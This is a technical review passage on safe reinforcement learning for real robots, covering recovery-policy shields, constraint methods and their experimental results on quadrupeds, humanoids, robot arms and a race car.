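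In the single hardware comparison, SLowRL raised the real Go2's average reward for jumping from −19 to −7 in an hour, while full fine-tuning with the same shield levelled off near −15. The pattern of foot contacts also became 9% more consistent. This is good evidence that the adapter speeds up learning on a real robot, at least for one task in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras. Daneshmand and colleagues don't report the number of falls or interventions during that hour, so the comparison is not evidence about falls.

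### Does a shield speed up learning?

Daneshmand and colleagues argue that a recovery policy speeds up learning because the robot can explore more boldly and loses less time to falls and restarts. They credit this for a 46.5% reduction in fine-tuning time, the average of 38% for the trot and 55% for the jump. Both reductions were measured in transfer between simulators.

The paper's own simulator comparison counts against this explanation, because full fine-tuning learned in a "nearly identical pattern" with and without the shield. The paper attributes this to there being fewer than 20 failures, but its table lists 69 failures for the unshielded jump. If the shield made no difference to full fine-tuning, SLowRL's faster learning more likely comes from its adapter and higher learning rate.

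The argument could still hold on hardware. A simulated robot returns to its starting position instantly, but someone has to pick up a real one, check it and sometimes repair it. Yang and colleagues reported that the unshielded methods could not collect even one batch on the A1 without a fall. To test the argument, a team would have to measure total time on the robot with and without a shield, and accept the falls that happen without one.

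A shield can also slow learning. In two-leg balance, the recovery policy controlled most of the steps in each batch, and those steps contained no information about what the learner policy would have done.

### When the recovery policy is not good enough

In simulation, researchers can count falls over much longer training runs. *SafeExplorer*, a method paper by the first author of SLowRL and three colleagues, reports fall counts for a simulated Go1 that learned to walk from scratch over 16 million steps. The results below are averages over ten runs.

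| Method | Falls on the simulated Go1 |
|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 17,458 |
| Shield, storing the proposed action with a penalty of 1 | 5,410 |
| Shield, storing the proposed action without a penalty | 1,753 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 830 |

The three shielded methods used the same recovery policy and the same kind of trigger. *SafeExplorer* leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update, because those actions did not come from the learner policy. It also trains the learner policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on recoveries that succeeded.

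The version with a penalty stores data the way Yang and colleagues did, but it lacks their forecast at handback and their conventional controller. It fell three times as often as the version without a penalty, so a penalty does not reliably reduce falls. The researchers found that both copies earned much less reward than *SafeExplorer*. This makes their fall counts harder to interpret, because a robot that barely walks has fewer chances to fall.

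Even the best result would mean many falls for a real robot. If each step lasted a fiftieth of a second, 16 million steps would take 89 hours, and 830 falls would average about one every six minutes. The researchers present the method as a correction to PPO and do not claim that a robot could train this way on hardware. The recovery policy still acted on about 5% of steps at the end of training, whereas the intervention rate dropped nearly to zero in the A1's efficient gait.

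Training with an unreliable recovery policy can cause more falls than training without one. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time from the states where a trained policy needed it, compared with 97% to 100% on the Go1. Ant fell about 37,600 times when trained with PPO without a shield, and about 55,200 times with the copy of Yang and colleagues' method. The researchers describe a cycle in which the learner policy keeps returning to dangerous states, the recovery policy keeps failing, and the learner policy never learns to avoid those states by itself. They recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before using it in any training.

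### Heavier robots and humanoids

Few other published runs combine learning on a real walking robot with a shield that overrides its actions. Most related work from 2025 and 2026 includes only one of the two. Shirwatkar and colleagues, for example, tested their shield on a real quadruped whose walking policy had stopped learning.

A heavy quadruped did learn without such a shield and without falling. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a 60-kilogram Unitree B1 to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each. Their method, ROGER, changes the weights in the reward as the robot approaches its limits. The weight on walking speed is $1-\Delta$, and the rest goes to penalties for tilting, with

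$$\Delta=\min\left\{\left(\frac{\text{roll}}{0.2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{pitch}}{0.2}\right)^2,\;1\right\}$$

where roll and pitch are estimates of the body's tilt in radians. At 0.1 radians in each direction, $\Delta$ is 0.5, and speed has half the total weight. At 0.15 radians in each, $\Delta$ reaches 1, and only the tilt matters. On one occasion the robot began to rock at around episode 220. The weights shifted toward the penalties, and the robot corrected its gait over the next five episodes at the cost of a little speed.

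The robot's body stayed within about 10 degrees of level throughout the 300 episodes, and the robot reached 0.3 metres per second after roughly 40 minutes. But ROGER never blocks an action, so other parts of the setup must have helped. The controller produces smooth rhythmic movements and varies its parameters only once per episode, which avoids the jerky exploration of a policy that adds noise at every step. The robot learned short steps with little foot lift. It also dragged a 15-kilogram wheeled frame with slack ropes that would have caught it in a fall. The same method could not guarantee that a less stable simulated hopper stayed upright.

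This result makes it harder to credit the shield alone for the two runs without falls on the A1. In those runs, too, a conventional controller converted the policy's outputs into motor torques, which may have kept the gait fairly stable even when those outputs were poor.

Humanoids are harder to protect because they are tall and balance on two feet. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid fine-tuned its walking on hardware with PPO while a robot-based training system protected and guided it. This protection comes from outside the robot, whereas a recovery policy has to use the robot's own legs to prevent a fall. The training adjusted a compact description of the robot's dynamics that the policy uses, so, like SLowRL, it changed only a small part of what the robot learned in simulation.

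*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studies a Unitree G1 humanoid with a shield that corrects its movements instead of switching to a recovery policy. The shield uses a *control barrier function*, a rule that makes the robot slow down as it approaches an obstacle. The learner policy follows a reference motion, such as reaching forward. When the reference motion passes through a ball, the shield holds the hand back, and the policy responds to the gap between the hand and its target by pushing forward again. In one such test, the robot oscillated violently and knocked the ball away.

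The CoFiT method fine-tunes the policy with the shield on and gives it information about the nearest obstacle, including its distance, its speed of approach and the changes in action that would lead away from it. The policy also receives a short history of the shield's corrections and is penalized for needing them. The fine-tuning appears to have been done in simulation, and the G1 was used for testing.

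On the real robot, an operator had to stop five of ten trials with a policy that had continued training without these additions, and none of ten with CoFiT. These stops count as residual failures because a person had to rescue the robot. The difference is probably not due to chance, though ten trials are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. CoFiT also reduced the time the real robot spent breaking the safety limits by 83%. In simulation, the reduction was 91% for the same base policy but only 21% for another, so the benefit depends heavily on the base policy.

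A robot that cannot recover its balance can still reduce the damage from a fall. In *SafeFall* (2025), a G1 predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and switches to a policy that spreads the impact over more time and more of the body and protects fragile parts. *SafeFall* tests this as protection for a robot in operation, without any learning on hardware. During training, such a policy could take over when a recovery policy fails, which would make the number of falls a poorer measure of the harm done.

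## Can a recovery policy prevent breakages while a robot arm learns?

A robot arm bolted to a bench cannot fall over, and in most positions it can simply stop, so the main danger is to the objects it handles. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, no recovery policy can undo the spill, and a person has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before training can continue. A sturdy quadruped, by contrast, can stand up after a fall and try again.

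The recovery policy has to act before an accident, and for some tasks that means before the arm touches anything. Once the gripper has struck a ball, for example, the ball keeps rolling whatever the arm does next.

Arm tasks also depend heavily on contact, which simulators model badly. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) lists soft objects such as sponges, marker traces on a whiteboard and poured water as still extremely hard to simulate accurately. Most of the methods below therefore don't learn about danger from a simulator.

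### Deliberate collisions on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran an early hardware test of a learned shield on an arm, using Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Its arms are delicate and expensive, and their cable drives make them imprecise. The robot had to move the tip of its tool from either of two starting positions to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The policy's only input was a 48-by-64-pixel overhead colour image.

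The researchers steered the tip toward obstacles, as in the navigation tasks, and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which included a collision or another broken limit. They trained the safety critic and the recovery policy on this data and then trained the task policy on the robot, without using a simulator at any stage.

The risk discount was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. With these values, a collision that is certain to happen has a risk of 0.050 five steps ahead and 0.028 six steps ahead, so even with a perfect critic, the robot would switch to recovery only in the last five steps before the collision.

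The researchers ran each method three times and scored it by the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method, a form of constrained optimization. It generally had both more successes and fewer violations, which matters because a robot that rarely attempts the task can also score well on this ratio. Recovery RL also did better on a second task, in which the arm had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace.

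On the real robot, unlike in most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations. The safety critic had rated the actions that caused them as acceptable, so a better recovery policy would not have helped, and neither would a human operator who intervened only when the shield triggered an alert.

### Learning about failure from demonstrations

FARL, the method in *Failure-Aware RL*, replaces this critic with a short forecast. It was developed for policies that start from human demonstrations and prepares three networks before the robot starts practising.

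1. A person steers the arm by remote control and records three kinds of demonstration: successful attempts, escapes from near-failures, and failures.
2. The task policy learns to imitate the successful attempts, then improves on the same recorded data with PPO's objective. The recovery policy learns from the escapes in the same way.
3. A *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, learns from the successes and the failures.

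The robot then practises, and PPO fine-tunes the task policy. The recovery policy and the world model stay frozen. The researchers say they froze the recovery policy because failures are too rare during practice to train on.

The world model compresses the robot's state into a short list of numbers, $z$. From $z$ and an action $a$, it predicts the next $z$ and the chance $C_\theta(z,a)$ that the step breaks a limit. At each control step it imagines the task policy acting for the next $H$ steps and adds up the predicted failures:

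$$C_H=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,C_\theta(z_i,a_i)\right]$$

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the model predicts failure chances of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for the current step and the next two. The discounted sum is $0+0.09+0.405=0.495$. If the threshold were 0.3, the recovery policy would take over.

This forecast assumes that the task policy stays in control, whereas the critic in Recovery RL learns from the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies. FARL's trigger therefore doesn't treat an action as safe just because the recovery policy could intervene later. It also can't detect accidents more than $H$ steps away.

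FARL starts from demonstrations on the real arm instead of a simulator, so its policy and trigger don't share a simulator's errors about friction and contact. Its coverage is much narrower, though. A simulator can produce millions of varied states, while FARL's world model on the real robot learns from a few dozen recordings of each kind and covers only the kinds of failure that the operator thought to demonstrate. Failure recordings are easy to make with an arm, since a person can steer the gripper into a wall at low speed. FARL's results are therefore good evidence about shielding a policy during fine-tuning, but only indirect evidence about crossing the sim-to-real gap.

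### Three tasks on a Franka arm

The researchers tested FARL on a Franka Emika Panda arm, with cameras and an object detector tracking the objects about five times a second. For each task, they recorded 40 to 80 demonstrations of each kind, which took a person 30 to 60 minutes in total. The arm then trained for 50 episodes on each task. The baseline, Uni-O4, is the same training method without the trigger and the recovery policy.

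| | Fragile push | Disturbed push | Bounded soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Push an object to a spot behind a wall | Push an object to a target | Kick a ball to a target on uneven turf |
| Danger | The object hits the wall | A person keeps moving a decorative flower into the way | The ball rolls out of bounds |
| Return without a shield | 343 → 369 | 263 → 308 | 513 → 616 |
| Return with FARL | 350 → 364 | 321 → 385 | 579 → 639 |

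FARL reduced failures by an average of 73.1%, counting failing steps rather than accidents. If an object stays pressed against the wall for ten steps, that could count as ten failures, although a person would have to intervene only once. A shield that shortened each contact would lower the count without preventing any accidents. The reduction in human rescues may therefore be larger or smaller than 73.1%.

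The experiment also didn't measure actual breakages. In the fragile push, the researchers assumed the object was fragile and counted any collision with the wall as damage. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it ignores how hard the object hit, which determines whether a real glass would break.

The results for return are less clear. The unshielded arm ended slightly higher on the fragile push, and FARL ended higher on the other two tasks. But FARL also started higher on those two, by 59 points on the disturbed push and 66 on soccer. The unshielded arm gained more during training on two of the three tasks, with 26 points against 14 on the fragile push and 103 against 60 on soccer.

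FARL's reported average improvement of 11.3% matches its average gain over its own starting returns. The same calculation gives 15.0% for the unshielded arm. The runs are too noisy to show whether the shield helped or hurt learning, because the starting returns varied by 120 to 150 points around each average, and an arm that starts lower has more room to improve.

### How many failures remain in simulation

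For longer training runs, the researchers built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks adapted from Meta-World, a standard collection of tasks for a simulated arm. The arm trained for a million steps on each task. Here they counted episodes that contained a failure, which is closer to the number of times a person would have to step in. On average, FARL had 43.6% fewer such episodes than the unshielded baseline.

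The FARL experiments also included two variants of the method. One replaced the world model's forecast with a safety critic like Recovery RL's. The other replaced the recovery policy with a planner that sampled many action sequences, discarded those the world model rated unsafe, and chose the one with the best predicted return.

| Failure episodes per million steps | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner for recovery |
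|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a fragile vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both components matter most in the soccer task, where the ball keeps moving by itself and the arm has little time to correct a mistake. In the vase task, the differences are smaller than the spread between FARL's runs (about 711 episodes). The planner's weak results suggest that the human or scripted escapes contain useful movements that a search through the world model doesn't find.

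Failures were frequent even with the full method, at one every 300 to 1,140 steps. At the Franka's five steps a second, that would be an accident every one to four minutes for 56 hours of practice. The hardware runs had fewer failures in total mainly because they were short.

Three constrained optimization methods did much worse than FARL when they fine-tuned the same starting policies. On the puck task, their final returns were between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. The researchers suggest that the objectives of these methods pull the policy away from what it had already learned. The comparison covers only returns, so it is unclear whether the constrained methods also caused more failures.

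### Does replacing risky actions improve the policy?

The researchers offer a theorem to explain why FARL should improve performance as well as safety. They call the replacement of risky actions in the stored data "action correction". The theorem states that

$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}}\ \ge\ \Delta J_{\text{baseline}}+\mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{risk}}(s)\right]\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

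Here $\Delta J$ is the improvement in return, $p_{\text{risk}}(s)$ is the chance that the task policy proposes a risky action in state $s$, and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is the chance that the recovery policy's action is itself risky. If 10% of proposed actions are risky, $\delta$ is 2 and the recovery policy never takes a risky action, FARL's return improves by an extra 0.2.

The theorem depends on the assumption that, wherever both safe and risky actions exist, the safe ones have an average advantage at least $\delta$ higher than the risky ones. Advantage measures task reward, so this assumes that safe actions earn more task reward on average. Replacing risky actions with safe ones therefore raises the average advantage by assumption.

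The assumption is plausible for soccer, because a ball that leaves the field can't reach the target. It is less plausible for pushing an object around a wall, because the shortest route passes close to the wall's edge. The riskier push may well earn a higher reward there unless collisions are also penalized.

The theorem's proof also needs recovery actions to be about as good for the task as the typical safe action, but its assumptions only require them to be safe. Suppose that in some state 80% of the task policy's proposals are safe, with an average advantage of 0.5, and 20% are risky, with an average advantage of −2. The gap $\delta$ is 2.5, so the theorem predicts a gain of 0.5 in this state. If the recovery policy lifts the gripper and backs away, that action is safe but might have an advantage of −3. Replacing the risky actions with it would then lower the average by 0.2.

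The last difficulty is that the proof defines improvement as the average advantage of the actions that the robot executes. Under the policy's own actions, a true advantage averages zero by definition, so the baseline's "improvement" is zero however well PPO trains it. For FARL, the quantity describes how much better the robot does while the recovery policy is helping, not what the task policy learns from the corrected data, which is where storing executed actions introduces bias. The Franka results don't settle the matter either. According to the theorem, FARL should improve more than the baseline, but it improved less on two of the three tasks, though the differences were within a wide margin of error.

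### Safety in the choice of actions

Hu and colleagues limit which actions the policy can propose, rather than correcting dangerous ones afterwards. Their robot, a Tiago, has two arms on a wheeled base and takes 17 command values at a time. It first learns a set of short behaviours in simulation, and a task policy then chooses among them on the real robot.

The simulator can be crude because it teaches only the behaviours and never the task. Each environment took less than 20 minutes to build and contained, for instance, a whiteboard but no marker traces to wipe off. A network called the *decoder* learns to turn a *latent action*, a code of five settings with four possible values each, into five seconds of motor commands. Its reward encourages each setting to control one thing, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, while leaving the others alone. Added to this is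 a safety reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}=-0.01\lVert a\rVert^2-0.1\lVert a-a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2-0.2\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{collision}}-0.05\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{force}}$$

The first two terms discourage large and abrupt commands. The others subtract a fixed amount whenever the robot collides with something or excessive force acts on it.

The decoder then stays frozen while the task policy learns on the real robot from camera images. In 50 minutes the robot carries out 30,000 low-level commands, but the policy chooses from the 1,024 codes only 600 times, which helps explain why it learns so quickly. The table lists successes in ten test attempts, followed by safety violations during training.

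| | Wipe a board | Wipe a board behind an obstacle | Push rubbish onto a tray | Sweep rubbish into a bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 9, with 1 violation | 8, with 4 | 9, with 0 | 7, with 0 |
| Learning from scratch on the robot | 0, with 8 | 0, with 22 | 0, with 6 | 0, with 9 |
| Real practice combined with simulation data | 4, with 34 | 2, with 37 | 3, with 26 | 0, with 33 |
| Simulation only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

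The method in the third row is the closest to ordinary unshielded fine-tuning. It had 130 violations, compared with 5 for SLAC, and succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts, barely more than the 8 without any practice on the robot. It also had almost three times as many violations as learning from scratch. A likely reason is that the robot had learned from the simulation data to approach the board and the table, where there was more to hit.

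SLAC's safety reward is probably only partly responsible for its safety results. The method also makes decisions less often, separates the effects of its settings and uses a different learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues removed several of these features one at a time and found that learning slowed, but they didn't remove the safety reward or report how these removals affected violations.

Four of the five violations occurred in the task with an obstacle. The simulation did not include the obstacle, so the decoder could not have learned to avoid it, and the task policy had to learn this on the real robot. Collisions lower the reward but remain possible because nothing checks a command before the motors carry it out. However, the robot always executes the latent action that the policy chose, so the training data has no mismatch between proposed and executed actions. The policy can perform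 only movements that the frozen decoder can produce, and Hu and colleagues expect that finer tasks may require the decoder to keep learning too.

### Air hockey within fixed limits

None of these methods takes a task policy from simulation and improves it on a real arm behind a hard safety check. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) did almost that in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*. Their KUKA arm learned in simulation to hit an air hockey puck into a goal and then trained for 3,000 more episodes on the real table, about 24 hours in all. A second arm put the puck back after each attempt.

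Their method, ATACOM, has no recovery policy and no trigger. Engineers write each limit as a function $k(s)$ that must stay at or below zero. For a gripper that must stay above the height $z_{\min}$, the function is $k=z_{\min}-z$. The method adds a variable $\mu$ for the room that is left, so that

$$k(s)+\mu=0,\qquad \mu\ge 0$$

The states that satisfy these conditions form a surface, the *constraint manifold* of the title. The controller translates every action of the policy into a movement along that surface. The speed at which the gripper can approach the limit falls as $\mu$ shrinks, and in the simplest version it is roughly proportional to $\mu$. With an illustrative constant of 3 per second, the gripper could descend at about 0.3 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres above the limit, but at only 0.03 metres per second at 1 centimetre. The policy can sample any action, and the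 arm slows down before it reaches the limit. In the air hockey task, 21 such limits covered the joint angles, the height of the gripper, the edges of the table and the height of the arm's other parts.

The policy scored on 87% of attempts in simulation and 12% on the real table. Fine-tuning raised the real-table rate to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner that hit the puck harder. The puck drifted more on the right side of the table because of uneven airflow, and the policy learned to allow for it.

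The policy got worse over the first 500 episodes, even though Liu and colleagues had first collected 100 episodes with the old policy and updated only the critic on them. As and colleagues tested a similar warm start, but found that they also had to delay the policy's updates on all three of their robots. Liu and colleagues instead updated the policy as often as the critic. They attribute the drop to the critic's errors about the real table, but the lack of a delay may also have contributed.

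The largest limit violation in the test episodes was close to zero. Liu and colleagues ran these tests in rounds of 100 after every 500 training episodes, so the result is weaker evidence about training, when the policy was exploring. In simulation, they counted violations throughout training and found at least one in 0.1% of episodes when the controller's model of the arm was correct. They found more when the model overestimated how fast the arm could move, because the arm couldn't carry out the commands meant to keep it safe. Underestimating the speed was generally safer, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less.

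This method limits only the arm's own position, which engineers can calculate accurately, so its safety doesn't depend on predicting the puck, which the simulator had modelled badly. Protecting a glass that the arm is pushing would require a limit on how the glass tips or cracks, and that again depends on a model of contact. The method also applies its limits only one step at a time, so an arm or mobile robot can obey every limit and still end up between several obstacles with no safe movement left.

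## Can vehicles and navigation robots improve while staying within their limits?

Braking can serve as a recovery policy for wheeled robots, which can usually stop without falling over. But a fast car needs room to brake, and a shield that checks only one step ahead may act too late. A parked car also earns little reward and collects no data about driving. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) instead use a complete driving policy that takes a cautious route to the goal. Their method, SOOPER, starts learning from this policy and falls back on it when the learner policy risks too much. They tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which is one of the few robots, along with the A1 and the Go2, on which a simulation-trained policy has improved behind a shield.

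### Adding up the cost of an episode

The car has to reach a point behind three tyres in a rectangular arena. Each step inside a tyre's radius incurs a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena incurs a cost of 1. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre at 2 metres per second incurs four times the cost of hitting it at 1 metre per second. The discounted sum of costs in an episode must, on average, stay within a budget $d$.

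Before each action, the shield computes

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

The sum is the cost the car has already incurred in this episode. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes the proposed action once and then follows the cautious policy. If $\Phi_t$ is below $d$, the car takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

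For example, suppose the budget is 10, the discount is 0.99, and a car 40 steps into an episode has already brushed a tyre at a cost of 3. The learner policy proposes passing close to the next tyre, and $Q_c$ for that action is 12. The discount for costs 40 steps in is $0.99^{40}\approx0.67$, so the total is $3+0.67\times12\approx11.0$, which is over the budget, and the cautious policy takes over. If the car had not touched the first tyre, the total would be 8.0, and the car would have carried out the learner's action.

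Recovery RL's trigger depends only on predicted future risk, so it applies the same threshold to a clean run as to one with several collisions. SOOPER becomes stricter as the car uses up its budget. Like the one-step estimator of Yu and colleagues, it evaluates the proposed action by assuming that the recovery policy acts next.

The estimate comes from a learned model of the car. Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data to predict the next state, the reward and the cost, and they treat the spread of the predictions as the model's uncertainty, $\sigma$. They then calculate

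$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\big(c_k+\lambda\lVert\sigma_k\rVert\big)\right]$$

with the cautious policy driving inside the model after the first action. The term with $\lambda$ adds a charge for every step that the model can't predict well. Wendl and colleagues would ideally use the worst cost under any plausible model, but finding it takes too much computation, and the charge stands in for it.

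In the example, the estimate of 12 might consist of 5 for the expected cost and 7 for uncertainty. After more driving around that tyre, the uncertainty might add only 3, which would lower the estimate to 8. The total would then be $3+0.67\times8\approx8.4$, so the car could cut past the tyre even after the first contact. Unlike the fixed, hand-written limits on the A1, this shield loosens where the robot has collected data.

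### Imagined episodes that end at the switch

The real steps are used to train the model. Each real record holds the state, the executed action and the next state, so a mismatch between the proposed and executed actions does not harm this training. The learner policy then practises in episodes that the model generates, where hitting a tyre causes no real damage.

Inside the model, the algorithm applies the same budget test. When an imagined action fails it, the episode ends, and the learner policy receives a final reward $\underline V(s_t)$, a deliberately low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that state:

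$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}\underline V(s_t) & \text{if } \Phi_t\ge d\text{, and the episode ends}\\[2pt] r(s_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the cautious policy would earn 20 on a corner. A reckless line through the corner breaks the budget, so it also earns 20, however fast it is. A clumsy line within the budget earns 15, and a good one earns 26. Training therefore favours the good line, or handing over to the cautious policy if the model contains no good line. The learner policy can earn more than 20 only by beating the cautious policy within the budget.

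If the final reward were 0, the clumsy line would earn more than handing over, and the learner policy could end up worse than the policy it started from. If it were 40, the learner policy would learn to trigger the switch, much as the A1 could have earned more reward by tipping over into its recovery policy. Earlier methods that ended episodes in this way required engineers to tune the final reward, while SOOPER calculates it from the cautious policy's expected reward.

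Wendl and colleagues removed the endings from the imagined episodes in two simulated tasks, the race car and a cart that has to swing a pole upright, but left the switching rule on. Costs remained high. With the endings, costs fell and the car switched to the cautious policy less and less often. Without them, the learner policy cannot learn from imagined episodes that a fast line will trigger the switch on the real robot. In another variant, they kept the switching rule and replaced the endings with a standard constrained optimization method. This variant stayed safe but learned more slowly and ended with lower reward on every task, so the shield accounts for the safety and the endings for much of the learning speed.

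A cautious start can also keep a robot from improving, because the best policy may be one that the model can't yet certify, and a robot that only repeats certified behaviour never gathers the data needed to certify more. Earlier methods solved this with a separate exploration phase, in which the robot ignores its task and may perform arbitrarily badly. SOOPER instead adds a bonus to the imagined reward for steps where the networks disagree. The learner policy then favours uncertain actions that still pass the budget test, and the uncertainty shrinks as the robot tries them.

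On the cart task, the cart explored too little when the bonus was too small, and earned less reward over the limited number of episodes when the bonus was too large.

### What the guarantee covers

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that outcomes and costs vary smoothly with states and actions, with known limits on how fast they change. It also assumes a *calibrated* model, meaning that the car's true behaviour always lies within the model's error bars, and a cautious policy that respects the budget under every model that is plausible before learning starts. If the real floor is more slippery than any of those models allows, the guarantee does not hold from the first episode onward.

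The race car doesn't meet the smoothness assumption, because its cost jumps from 0 to the full kinetic energy when the car crosses a tyre's radius, and its velocity changes abruptly on impact. The theory also models the car with kernels, a statistical tool with known error bars, while the experiments use neural networks, whose error bars are only estimates.

Theory and practice also differ in how they set the weight on uncertainty, $\lambda$. In the theorem, $\lambda$ includes the factor $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(1+\sqrt{d_S})$, where $d_S$ is the number of state variables. For a discount of 0.99 and six state variables, this factor is about 340, and $\lambda$ also includes further factors for the noise and the confidence level. A weight that large would probably stop the learner policy at almost every step. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is a tunable setting. On the cart task, a higher value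 kept the costs within the budget more reliably but gave less reward.

One step of the proof also appears to fail when the robot's motion is noisy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car is equally likely to skid or grip after an action. If the cautious policy finishes the episode, the total cost will be 14 after a skid and 4 after a grip. The average is 9, so the shield allows the action. After a skid, the cautious policy takes over and the total is 14. After a grip, the shield recalculates the total, and the learner policy can use nearly all of the 6 units to spare, bringing the total to almost 10. The average can therefore be close to 12, which is over the budget.

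The proof treats episodes with and without a switch separately, so it does not account for the fact that lucky episodes no longer make up for unlucky ones. This problem disappears without noise, and the penalty for uncertainty leaves a margin that may cover it in practice. Letting the cautious policy hand back control would make the problem worse for the same reason. The proof assumes that the cautious policy, once in control, keeps it until the episode ends, but the switching rule as printed repeats the test at every step.

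A second theorem concerns performance. The *cumulative regret* is the reward that the robot loses over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy, and Wendl and colleagues bound it by

$$R(N)\le\mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's dynamics. If $\Gamma$ were constant, the average loss per episode would halve each time the number of episodes quadrupled. In fact $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the bound is useful only if it grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. Its main advance over earlier results is that it counts the reward lost during training, not just the quality of the final policy.

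### The race car

The real car makes 60 decisions a second, and both its motors and the motion-capture system that tracks it have delays. Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy in a simulator built from physical equations, then continued training on the car. Across five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and kept the cost within budget throughout.

The doubled reward may overstate how much the driving improved. The cautious policy gives up reward by design, so it is a low baseline. The car also earns a bonus for every step it spends close to the goal. In a 200-step episode, a car that arrives after 100 steps instead of 150 collects that bonus for 100 steps instead of 50. This nearly doubles its reward, although its driving time falls by only a third.

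Staying within the budget is also a weaker result than avoiding collisions, because a gentle touch adds little to the cost and a car can brush tyres without violating the constraint. Wendl and colleagues plot the mean cost over the five runs with its standard error, so a single run could exceed the budget even if the mean is below it. This is the right way to test a constraint on average cost, but an engineer who wants to know how often the car hits a tyre would need a count of contacts.

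In a second experiment, the cautious policy came from recorded data instead of a simulator. The simulation-trained policy first drove the real car for 25,000 steps. Wendl and colleagues put this at roughly ten minutes of data, although at 60 steps a second the driving alone takes about seven. They then trained a policy on this data with penalties on both reward and cost wherever the model was uncertain. Across five more runs, SOOPER again improved on its starting policy and stayed within the safety constraint. Training on real data avoids the simulator's errors about tyre grip, but collecting that data still required a safe enough policy.

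These are among the clearest hardware results for a shield during fine-tuning, because the method checks every action, the policy is first trained in simulation, and the runs are repeated. The car that As and colleagues fine-tuned had no shield and only had to park.

In simulated comparisons with three other methods, only SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, one of which involved a race car. Two of the other methods were standard constrained optimization methods. The third, SAILR, ends episodes when its recovery policy takes over, like SOOPER. To imitate the sim-to-real gap, the researchers trained the simulated car's starting policy with a model that ignores how tyres interact with the ground, and tested it with one that includes this interaction.

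Another simulated experiment compared SAILR, which recovered with a hand-written brake, with SOOPER, which recovered by driving carefully. A robot had to reach goals among vases and danger zones. Both methods started from the same trained policy, and the researchers halved the goal's radius after training it. SAILR stayed within the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose recovery policy could already find the larger goal. The brake may not be the only cause, because the methods also differ in their recovery triggers and training. When the learner policy started from scratch, neither kind of recovery policy led to success within 200 episodes. Much of the benefit of a cautious policy therefore comes from using it as a starting point.

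With SOOPER, simulated robots also stayed within their limits when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to motor commands that range from −1 to 1, though the cautious policies had trained without such errors. On a harder navigation task, three policies with different degrees of caution led to similar final performance.

### Where the cautious policy comes from

All of this depends on a policy that is safe on the real robot before learning starts there. For their simulated experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained this policy with *SPiDR*, which treats disagreement between randomized simulators as a sign of danger.

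Ordinary domain randomization averages the cost over many simulators, so a policy that is safe in most of them and dangerous in a few can still meet the cost limit. If the real robot resembles one of those few, the average understates its cost. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. That term includes the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for a discount of 0.99, so small errors in predicting each step can add up to a large error in the total cost.

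Nobody can measure this distance without the real robot, so *SPiDR* uses the variance of the simulators' predictions instead. The training cost of a step becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\left(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\right)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th state variable of the next state in simulator $i$. If three simulators predict that hard braking leads to a sideways slide of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second, the variance is 0.04, and a $\lambda$ of 10 adds 0.4 to the cost of braking hard. If they predict 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 for gentle braking, the addition is only 0.001. The policy learns to brake early and gently, because the simulators agree about what happens then. In one recorded run of a quadruped, the disagreement spiked at moments when the robot stumbled or flipped.

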